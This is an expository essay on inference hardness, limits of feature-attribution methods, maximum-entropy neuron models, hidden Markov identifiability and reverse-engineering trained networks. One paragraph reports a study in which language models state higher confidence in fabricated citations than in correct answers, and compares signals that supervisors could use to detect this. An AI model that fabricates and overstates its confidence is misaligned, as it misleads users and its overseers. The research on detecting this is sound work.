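Computing a marginal from a Bayesian network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)". Let A, B and C be fair coins, add a variable for each bracket that is 1 when the bracket is true, and add a final variable that is 1 when both brackets are true. Four of the eight ways to set A, B and C make the formula true, so the final variable is 1 with probability 4/8. In general, this marginal equals the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. If we could always compute it quickly, we could quickly tell whether any formula can be satisfied by checking whether the marginal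 is above zero. This is a standard example of a problem with no known efficient general method. With 300 coins there are about 10⁹⁰ settings, even though each probability table in the network can stay tiny.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in this sense, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later showed that even crude approximation can be hard, as *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) recounts. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that counting the satisfying settings is intractable even for some very simple formulas, including those without any "not", which can be satisfied by making every variable true. Approximating the count is also intractable for most of the restricted classes Roth studied. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019)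 places both counting and probabilistic inference among the "#P-complete" problems, the hardest of the standard counting problems.

These results describe the worst case and assume that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Inference is easy in many useful networks. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) discusses two kinds. Networks of bounded treewidth, such as the running-total network, have diagrams close enough to a tree that a computer can work through them a few variables at a time. For networks with no conditional probabilities near 0 or 1, Dagum and Luby found a fast approximate method. This second exception excludes logic puzzles and exclusive-or, whose conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1.

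Sampling from a distribution is often easier than calculating its probabilities. According to Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, under standard assumptions, a computer can efficiently sample some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute. A language model, for example, gives the probability of a whole text directly, but the exact probability that the tenth token is "rain" is a sum over roughly 10⁴² possible beginnings. Generating 10,000 texts and counting how often an event occurs gives a good estimate for common events, but is almost useless for an event with a probability of one in a billion, which may be the kind that a safety auditor cares about.

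### What partial dependence plots and Shapley values miss

Popular methods for explaining trained systems also summarise a function of many variables by averaging over most of them. They average the function's output rather than adding up probabilities, but they can lose the same kind of information.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw it, an analyst fixes the feature at some value, gives the other features the values they have in the data, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

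PDⱼ(xⱼ) = average of f(xⱼ, other features)

Suppose the model computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent fair coin flips. The average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, so a plot of the average output against x₁ is a flat line. This suggests that x₁ has no effect, but changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed always changes the output.

Liu and Hiabu (2026) show in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that this happens generally. A prediction function can be expanded like log p into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interaction effects for pairs and larger groups of features. A feature's partial dependence function is the constant plus that feature's main effect, so it contains nothing about interactions.

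Shapley values include interactions. In cooperative game theory, they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players, and here they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. In Liu and Hiabu's formula, a feature receives its own main effect, half of each pair effect it takes part in, a third of each triple effect, and so on. For exclusive-or at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so each feature receives 0.25. A model that added two separate effects of 0.25 would produce the same values, so a reader who saw only those values could not tell the two models apart.

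The parts of a Shapley value can also cancel. Take two features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model

f = s₁ + 2s₁s₂

When s₁ = +1 and s₂ = −1, the output is −1. The main effect of s₁ is +1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its Shapley value is zero. But changing s₁ to −1 would raise the output to +1, so a zero Shapley value does not mean that the feature was irrelevant to this prediction.

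Computation time is another problem. *STRIDE* (2025) points out that computing exact Shapley values requires going through every subset of the features, about a billion for 30 features, and still gives only a single number per feature. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that correlated inputs also cause trouble for partial dependence plots, because the averages then include combinations that never occur. In the example of Portuguese school grades, such a plot could be based partly on combinations of features that no student has.

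Analysts can recover some of the missing information. Individual conditional expectation plots draw one curve per data point instead of averaging them. For exclusive-or, they show a rising line when x₂ = 0 and a falling line when x₂ = 1, which reveals the interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) surveys numerical measures such as Friedman's H-statistic, the share of a two-feature effect's variation that the two single-feature effects do not explain, which is 100% for exclusive-or. Versions of the Shapley value assign credit to groups of features up to a chosen size, and researchers have scaled the search for interactions to large language models by looking for a small number of important ones. These methods work if the important interactions are few or involve small groups.

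Liu and Hiabu propose a different kind of model, built from products of one-feature functions. Exclusive-or suits this approach, because it equals

x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂

The method competes with black-box models on standard prediction tasks. For each product, the partial dependence plots recover the factors up to a constant. One-feature plots can therefore describe an interaction if the function is a sum of a few products and the analyst plots each product separately. With hundreds of products, the reader would again have to work out how they combine.

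### When pairs are nearly enough

Exclusive-or is an artificial example, and most real distributions may have few interactions, or mostly pairwise ones. The best-known evidence on this comes from the eye.

For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 neurons in a salamander's retina as it responded to films of natural scenes, and noted which neurons fired in each 20-millisecond window. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, with 90% of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Even so, a model that treated the neurons as independent predicted that ten of the 40 would fire together once every three weeks, when this actually happened several times a minute.

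Schneidman and colleagues then fitted a pairwise maximum-entropy model. Of all the distributions that match the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations, it is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no structure beyond what those measurements require. It has the form

p(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ is +1 if neuron i fires and −1 if it is silent, hᵢ sets its tendency to fire, Jᵢⱼ links each pair, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this as the Ising model of magnetism.

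For ten neurons, the full joint distribution has 1,023 free parameters and the pairwise model has 55. The pairwise model still captured about 90% of the total correlation, which is the gap in entropy between the independent model and the data. Distinguishing its predictions from the real distribution would typically take thousands of observations. The result held for different films and for guinea pig retinas, and the model captured over 95% for cortical neurons grown in a dish. For three variables related by exclusive-or, the same method would treat them as independent coin flips and capture 0% of the total correlation.

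This is strong evidence that a real joint distribution can be much simpler than its size suggests, but it comes from small groups of neurons. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argued that little can be learned about large groups from small ones. Let q be the average probability that a neuron fires in one window, and N the number of neurons. When Nq is well below one, several neurons rarely fire together. The independent model's error then comes mainly from pairs and grows like (Nq)², while the pairwise model's comes mainly from triples and grows like (Nq)³. The share of the correlation that the pairwise model misses is therefore roughly proportional to Nq, and is small whatever the true distribution is. For ten neurons with q = 1/100, Nq is only 0.1, so the pairwise model is almost guaranteed to fit well.

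The retinal neurons fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second, so Nq for ten of them would be between 0.06 and 0.9. That is close enough to the safe range for the objection to matter. Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, reply that this kind of approximation already breaks down in the retina at 15 neurons, so it cannot explain later successes with more than 100. Both points seem right. The original result was weaker evidence than it looked, and only recordings of larger groups could show whether it held for them.

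### Larger groups of neurons

The results for larger groups are mixed. In the retina, according to Meshulam and Bialek, the pairwise model first showed errors at 40 neurons, where its prediction of how often all of them were silent was off by a few per cent. The errors grew with group size. Researchers corrected for this by also fitting the model to the probability of each possible number of neurons firing at once. For 100 neurons, this adds about 100 numbers to the pairwise model's 5,050. The extended model predicts correlations among triples well, although its errors are about three times the measurement error.

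The pairwise model does worse in the cortex. Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, analysed up to 100 neurons at a time in freely moving rats. The model captured close to 100% of the correlation only in very small groups. This share fell to about 20% at around 40 neurons and then levelled off. They also found that a model could predict triple correlations, or the number of neurons firing together, fairly well while doing poorly on the distribution as a whole. Studies that report only those easier tests may therefore make pairwise models look better than they are.

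Fitting also becomes harder. Computing Z exactly means summing 2ᴺ terms, so Olsen and colleagues had to approximate it for large groups. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that with correlations typical of the cortex, the standard fitting procedure can break down at about 50 neurons. The fitted models can also predict a state that nobody has observed, in which up to 90% of the neurons are active for long periods.

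A pairwise model that fits well may still be hard to understand. It is far smaller than the full table, but a reader would have to work out how its 5,050 numbers act together. Meshulam and Bialek also caution that there is no reason to treat the links between pairs as physical connections between cells. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) adds that a good low-order fit does not rule out higher-order interactions in how neurons respond to their inputs.

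In *Successes and failures of simple statistical physics models*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while mice ran along a virtual track. They fitted pairwise models to groups of 100 neurons. Some groups contained nearly all the recorded neurons within a circle of radius 0.07 millimetres. Others were scattered over a larger area, but the researchers chose them to have similar distributions of firing rates and pairwise correlations to the compact groups. Every prediction they tested for the compact groups agreed with the data to within experimental error. The model failed for the scattered groups. For example, it predicted the wrong probability for any number of neurons above three firing together.

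The two kinds of group had such similar pairwise statistics that no one could have predicted from them which groups the pairwise model would fit. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that neurons interact mainly with their neighbours, so a tight circle comes closer to containing a complete network than a scattered sample, which leaves out most of the neighbours.

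## Fully and partially observable states

A state is fully observable if we can measure all of its relevant variables, and partially observable if we can measure only some of them, or noisy functions of them. The recordings of scattered neurons are an example of partial observability. What we can observe limits what we can learn about how a system works, but observing everything does not guarantee understanding. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can observe every part of it and still not understand it.

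### Counting transitions

A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present one. If we can see the states, we can estimate these probabilities by counting. Suppose that rain follows a Markov chain with two states, and that someone notes on 1,001 consecutive nights whether it rained. The record contains 1,000 transitions:

| | Next night rainy | Next night dry | Total |
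|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Dry night | 120 | 580 | 700 |

The estimated probability of rain is 180/300 = 0.60 after a rainy night and 120/700, or about 0.17, after a dry one. As with the wet pavement, these frequencies are also the maximum likelihood estimates. The typical error of the first estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 0.03, and a longer record would reduce it.

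Observing the states makes learning much easier. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that builds readable theories of sequences of sensor data. The paper points out that a learner that receives the states only has to learn the transitions between them. Other learners also have to work out what the hidden states are and how they produce the observations.

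Counting works only if states recur. The particle-physics network has so many possible patterns of active units that an observer could record the pattern for every input and never see the same one twice. This hardly matters when we have a network's weights, because they specify exactly how each layer's activity leads to the next.

### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, the states still follow a Markov chain, but the observer sees only an output whose probabilities depend on the current state. *An Introduction to Hidden Markov Models* (Rabiner and Juang, 1986) illustrates this with urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn, draws a ball, announces its colour and puts it back, then picks the next urn with probabilities that depend on the current one. The listener hears only the colours. The model consists of the probabilities for the starting urn, for moves between urns, and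 for the colours in each urn.

The listener can't count moves between urns directly, so the usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, estimates the counts. It starts from guessed parameters and uses them to compute the probability that each ball came from each urn. If a red ball came from urn 1 with probability 0.7, the method adds 0.7 of a red ball to the tally for urn 1 and divides the other 0.3 among the remaining urns. It tallies moves between urns the same way, re-estimates all the parameters from these tallies, and repeats. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the procedure can stop short of the best fit.

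### Belief states

A robot in an office building has a similar problem, except that its own actions also affect the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent always knows the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, it receives only an observation that depends on the state, so two corridors may look the same to it.

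Such an agent can keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given its actions and observations so far. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where cell 3 is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other cells look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and goes west with probability 0.1. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

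Suppose that the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. It tries to move east and does not see the goal:

| Cell | Belief before | After the move | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

We get the middle column by adding the probabilities of all the ways to reach each cell. The agent ends up in cell 1 if it started there and the move failed, or if it started in cell 2 and went west, which gives 0.333 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.067. The agent then doesn't see the goal, which rules out cell 3. The other three probabilities sum to 0.667, so we divide each by 0.667 to make them sum to one. If the agent tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the belief in cell 4 rises to 0.736, but it never reaches one because every move could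 have failed.

The general formula, with b for the old belief and b′ for the new one after action a and observation o, is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. The sum runs over all previous states s, and the denominator makes the beliefs sum to one.

If the agent has computed the belief state correctly, no further detail about its past would improve its predictions. The belief state is therefore itself a state that the agent can fully observe, although it consists of continuous probabilities instead of one of four cells. Researchers have found encodings of belief states inside transformers, the networks behind current language models. The agent needs T and O to update its beliefs, but someone who tries to infer them from the observations alone may find that many different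 models fit equally well.

### Different hidden states, identical outputs

The clearest case is a linear system. Suppose that a list of hidden numbers x changes at each step by x(new) = Ax, where A is a matrix, and that we see only the output y = Cx. Choose any invertible matrix M and describe the hidden state by z = Mx instead. Then

z(new) = (MAM⁻¹) z

y = (CM⁻¹) z

The outputs are identical because each M⁻¹ undoes an M. If a system has 1,500 hidden numbers, M has 2.25 million entries, and we can choose them freely as long as M is invertible.

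In the earlier example of sums and differences, let the hidden quantities be a and b, with a(new) = 2a + b and b(new) = a + 2b, and let the output be a. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the outputs are 1, 2, 5, 14. Now take a system with hidden quantities u and v, both starting at 1, where u triples at each step, v never changes, and the output is (u + v)/2. Its outputs are also 1, 2, 5, 14, and they continue to match the first system's at every later step. The hidden quantities affect each other in the first system but not in the second, so we can't tell from the outputs whether they interact.

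The outputs do determine the growth factors, 3 and 1, because in both systems each output is four times the previous one minus three times the one before that. The two systems are also strongly isomorphic, like the two descriptions in the earlier example. But if either system also contained a third quantity that never affected the output, the two would be only weakly isomorphic, and no one observing the outputs could tell that the quantity was there.

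Hidden Markov models have the same problem. Rabiner and Juang describe a person behind a curtain who tosses coins and calls out only the results. Oxford Phonetics Laboratory's *Coin-Toss Model 2* notes that a model with one state is enough to represent a single coin of any bias, so a single fair coin would explain a fair sequence. But the person could also be switching between two fair coins. The probabilities of the results would be the same however often the person switched, so listening for longer would never reveal the number of coins.

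Coins can be biased without the results showing it. In another of Rabiner and Juang's models, one coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the person tosses a fair coin each time to decide which to use. They call this model distinguishable from the fair coins, but that seems to be a mistake. Each toss gives heads with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, independently of the others because the person chooses afresh every time.

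The listener can detect the two coins if the person tends to keep using the same one. Suppose the person keeps the same coin with probability 0.9. Two consecutive tosses are then both heads with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, and two tosses with one other between them are both heads with probability 0.29. The excess over 0.25 falls from 0.05 to 0.04, a factor of 0.8. If the probability of keeping the coin is s, this factor is 2s − 1, so s must be 0.9. Dividing 0.05 by 0.8 gives 0.0625, the square of 0.25, so each coin's probability of heads differs from 0.5 by 0.25. A listener who knows that there are two coins and that the set-up is symmetrical can recover all the hidden probabilities, but not which coin the person thinks of as the first.

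### When outputs determine a hidden Markov model

A model is identifiable if the available observations fit only one model in its class, up to harmless relabelling. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that three consecutive outputs are enough to identify a hidden Markov model under these conditions:

- We know the number of hidden states.
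- The transition matrix has full rank, so no row is a weighted combination of the others. The person who chose a coin afresh each time violated this condition, because both rows were (0.5, 0.5).
- The output distributions are linearly independent, so no state's distribution is a weighted combination of the others' (with negative weights allowed).

"Three consecutive outputs" means their exact joint distribution, which an observer would have to estimate from many triples. The proof uses the fact that the three outputs are independent once we know the middle hidden state, so their joint distribution is a sum with one term per hidden state, each a product of three distributions. With only two outputs, we could usually write the joint distribution as such a sum in many ways, for the same reason that we could change coordinates in the linear system. With three, a theorem that goes back to Joseph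 Kruskal shows that the sum is unique under these conditions.

*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) weakens the last condition. The output distributions only have to differ from one another, provided that the chain mixes well enough to keep visiting all its states. These conditions also identify the number of states. However, the proof uses longer stretches of output. For a ten-state model that starts in its long-run proportions, it uses 21 consecutive outputs, whose joint distribution has about two million entries even if each output is only heads or tails.

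Alexandrovich and colleagues also show that if some states have the same output distribution, we may be able to merge them without changing the observed process. In that case, we can't identify the transitions among the original states. This happens with the modulo-4 counter if we feed it random bits and see only whether its output is "even" or "odd".

Dependence over time makes identification possible here. As *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) explains, we generally can't identify a plain mixture, in which each observation comes from a freshly chosen hidden state, without assuming something about the shape of the output distributions. Hidden Markov models also avoid part of the problem with marginals. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) states that the distribution of 2r consecutive outputs completely determines the distribution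 of a process with r hidden states. The distribution of four consecutive tosses is therefore enough for two coins, whereas the parity rule for 21 coin-like variables could not be detected from any 20 of them.

These conditions depend on the class of model. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) requires a full-rank transition matrix for ordinary hidden Markov models, but not for semi-Markov models, where the time spent in each state has its own distribution. All the results assume that we know the output distribution exactly. Rabiner and Juang warn that 50 to 100 tosses may be too few to estimate a model of ten coins reliably.

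### Recovering the factors behind images

Researchers who train networks on images often hope to recover the separate factors that vary across the images, such as an object's size and brightness. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one real factor changes only one of its numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation from unlabelled images alone is impossible in general without assumptions about the models and data.

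For a simple case of their theorem, let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, and suppose that they are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Define

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors w₁ and w₂ are also independent and follow the same curve. A model that draws w₁ and w₂, converts them back to size and brightness, and produces the image will generate the same images with the same probabilities. But changing w₁ alone changes both size and brightness. Nobody could tell from the images whether the factors were z₁ and z₂ or w₁ and w₂. The theorem shows that a similar mixing exists for any continuous distribution in which the factors are independent, including distributions that a simple rotation would change.

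Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test how much this matters in practice. They compared six methods on seven data sets, with six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random starts. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was apparently no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They note that disentanglement may still be possible despite the theorem, since real data may have structure that a learner can exploit, but researchers have to state what structure they are assuming.

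Later results do this in several ways. Most concern independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Suppose that each image is labelled with one of two conditions, and that in the second condition size has a variance of 4 while brightness still has a variance of 1. Then w₁ and w₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second condition, so they are no longer independent. Only the original factors are independent in both conditions, so the label removes the ambiguity. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2020. As *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarises it, the sources are identifiable up to a separate transformation of each one if their distributions vary richly enough with an observed extra variable.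 For example, a learner might recover the logarithm of brightness, but not a mixture of brightness and size.

*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* uses changes over time in place of labels. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes other approaches, which assume that each source affects only a few of the observed variables or that the sources influence one another sparsely. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves identifiability without labels, assuming that the way the factors produce the data meets an orthogonality condition and that at most one factor is normally distributed. This proof is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the orthogonality condition is the kind of assumption they said was necessary, though the paper presents the proof as a direct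 challenge to the theorem.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the two main identifiability results with extra variables hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so a researcher can't use them to work out how many images to collect.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

Neuroscientists have found the same ambiguity in a circuit of a few cells. The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls a lobster's stomach muscles, produces a three-part pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a version of this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They used five or six variants of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

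About 20% of the circuits, or 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if each of 15 features of its rhythm, such as burst length, was within two standard deviations of the average in the recordings. In total, 452,516 circuits passed. One pair with very similar rhythms differed by at least a factor of three in every connection strength and membrane property that the paper displays. Even among circuits that agreed to within 10% on all 15 features, the strengths of most synapses varied across the whole range that would affect the receiving cell.

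The rhythm does provide some information about the circuit. One synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in the real animal. But nobody could work out most of the other strengths from the rhythm. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters also vary in the real ganglion, by a factor of two to six in experiments.

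Experimenters can learn more by disturbing the circuits. Extreme temperatures make the pyloric rhythm "crash" in different ways in different animals, according to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes 100 model circuits that had similar rhythms but widely spread parameters, and differed in how well they withstood random changes to those parameters. Researchers can also estimate the whole distribution of settings that fit the data instead of looking for a single answer, as *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does with a neural network for a version of the circuit with 31 parameters.

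A reconstruction that matches only a trained network's behaviour is in the same position as a model that matches only the rhythm.

### What the network sees and what we see

When people call a state "hidden" in discussions of machine learning, they may mean that the trained system can't observe its target, or that we can't observe the trained system. These are independent of each other:

| | We have the weights | We see only outputs |
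|---|---|---|
| The network receives the target's full state | A chess network with published weights | The same network behind a website |
| The network receives part of it | An open-weight language model | A commercial chatbot |

A chess network can receive everything about the position that matters under the rules. The weather networks' inputs left out most of the atmosphere, and language models receive only text.

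Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, discuss both kinds of limit but present them as one. They define an observation model as a function from a system's internal state to what it exposes to its supervisors. Under text-only observation, supervisors see only the finished answer. Some providers also expose log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was.

One theorem concerns a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, an honest model should report its findings, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model that receives only the question has the same distribution of responses in both cases, so its probability of responding correctly can't exceed one half in both. The proof depends only on the world being hidden from the model, not on what the supervisor can see, so publishing the weights would not help.

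The experiments test what supervisors can observe. Each signal's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a fabricated one, so 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 across four model families, which means the models tended to sound surer of fabrications. The entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.757. It provides useful information that the text does not contain, but it beat the text-based methods by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and it tended to rank fabricated citations above correct answers.

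Someone who sees only a network's outputs can still choose its inputs, which the listener behind the curtain could not do. Choosing inputs may expose many hidden differences, as disturbing the lobster circuits did, but it can't expose all of them. For example, no input distinguishes the two-state parity machine from the modulo-4 counter, so someone who sees only outputs can establish at most a weak isomorphism, unless they make assumptions like those in the identifiability theorems.

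Publishing the weights removes this limit, because we can then compare internal states directly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* distinguishes opacity that comes from the nature of a model from opacity with other causes, such as restricted access. Publishing the weights solves only the problem of restricted access, and a model still has too many weights to survey. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about training, which remains opaque even to researchers with full access to the learning mechanism.

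The lobster circuit has a milder form of the same problem. Bittner, Palmigiano and colleagues (2021) observe in *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* that biologists know all of the circuit's connections, but that in realistic models the relationship between the parameters and the rhythm is complicated. A modeller who can read every parameter of such a model may still need a computer to find out what it will do.

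Full access can also leave the most useful variables hidden. We directly observe the activity of a network's units, but a concept may be spread over many units, as size and brightness are spread over w₁ and w₂. Someone looking for the concepts then faces the problem that Locatello and colleagues described, and has to assume something about what a natural set of factors looks like. They have advantages over a learner with only images, since they can change the activity of individual units and see what happens, but they are still searching for a description that the weights don't supply.

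Evans and colleagues think it is hard to understand what a system has learned when it represents the hidden state as vectors and changes to that state as tables of weights. Their program instead writes its theories as logical rules about objects. They admit that such rules also become less readable as their number grows, but they expect even a large set to be easier to follow than a large table of numbers.

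A model can therefore be either observable or surveyable without being the other. The model of two biased coins has a hidden state, but anyone can take in its few probabilities. Observers of a network with published weights face no hidden state and can make a strongly isomorphic reconstruction by copying the file, but the copy is no easier to survey than the original.

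## What researchers have recovered from trained networks

Researchers have copied networks almost exactly using only their outputs, and the copies were as hard to understand as the originals. Attempts to extract a shorter description have had mixed results, including an algorithm short enough to write on a blackboard and a nonsensical law of gravity.

### Recovering every parameter

In *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024), Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues reconstructed networks that they could query but not inspect. They knew the architecture in advance (the number of units, their connections and their activation functions) and assumed a standard kind of training, but did not know the training data.

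Their largest network had about 1.6 million parameters and a single hidden layer, and their deepest had about 116,000 parameters and seven layers, including the input. In both cases, no recovered parameter was off by more than about 0.0001, and the reconstructions gave every test image the same label as the originals. The method sometimes failed, especially on deep, narrow networks, but it worked at least two thirds of the time in every experiment they report.

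This is very nearly a strong isomorphism. The answers determine the parameters only up to changes that don't affect the answers. For example, with the activation function that Goldfeder and colleagues mostly used, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer the same. They therefore compared each copy with the most similar equivalent version of the original, in which each hidden unit has a partner in the copy.

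Goldfeder and colleagues knew the architecture, which excluded most of the other networks that would give the same answers. Their result is therefore consistent with the example of the parity machines, which nobody can tell apart from outside.

Researchers hope that recovered weights will make networks less of a black box, for instance by showing how a network's parts are related. This could help people who previously had no access to the weights. But a perfect copy is as large as the original, so it only puts them in the position of the company that trained the network, which may not understand it either.

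### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its hidden state. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav took recurrent networks that had learned to accept or reject strings of symbols and extracted much smaller machines from them. These were finite automata, like the two-state parity reporter, meant to accept and reject the same strings as the networks.

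Researchers adapted a method that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings are acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a string that it classifies incorrectly. The learner assigns two strings to the same state unless adding some continuation to both makes one acceptable and the other not. For parity, 1 and 111 share a state because adding the same digits to both always gives the same result.

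Running a trained network on a single string shows how the network classifies that string, but it doesn't show whether a whole automaton matches the network. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the automaton with a coarse map of the network's hidden states, which they refined whenever it was too coarse.

The automaton is a weak match for the network, since it reproduces only the network's classifications and merges hidden states that behave alike. Even so, the extraction revealed errors in one network that had learned to recognise email addresses. That network made no mistakes on its training or test data, but it misclassified some short strings that the extraction found. Someone who had copied all of its parameters would have had no particular reason to try those strings.

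The method depends on the existence of a small automaton to find. No finite automaton can check whether brackets are balanced at every depth of nesting, so the method can only produce larger and larger approximations for a network trained on brackets.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They then recovered the algorithm it had learned, including the steps between input and output. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe this as a full reverse-engineering of what the network learned, and say it goes further in examining a network's internals than the other work they survey.

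The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. To add a and b, the network combines the stored values according to a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c the score

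cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other.

One circle is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The network used five such frequencies. Removing one of them from its activity seriously damaged its predictions, while removing the frequencies that the algorithm doesn't use did not.

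This match covers the intermediate steps as well as the answers, so it is much closer to a strong isomorphism than an automaton is. It is still approximate, and it holds for patterns spread over many units rather than for single units. People learned from it how the network adds, and anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method, even though the network has more than 220,000 weights. Nobody had programmed the network to add whole numbers with cosines, and few programmers would think of doing so.

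Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can use a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies on the line halfway between the two points, and the network can compute the sum from that line. But if a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the line is hard to determine. A Pizza network therefore gives less decisive scores for such pairs, whereas the Clock's scores do not depend on a − b. Fairly small changes to the architecture, such as limiting how much attention could vary with the input, switched networks from one algorithm to the other. Some networks also ran several algorithms in parallel.

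Clock and Pizza networks are weakly isomorphic in that their final answers match, but they compute those answers differently. Someone who fully understood one and assumed the other worked the same way would be mistaken.

### Belief states in transformers

In both of those projects, the network's task had a single correct answer. Work on transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models has come closest to extracting an explicit probabilistic model. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from a small hidden Markov model called Mess3, trained a transformer to predict the next token, and searched its activations for an ideal observer's belief states.

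Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version they used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who knows all this would hold these beliefs:

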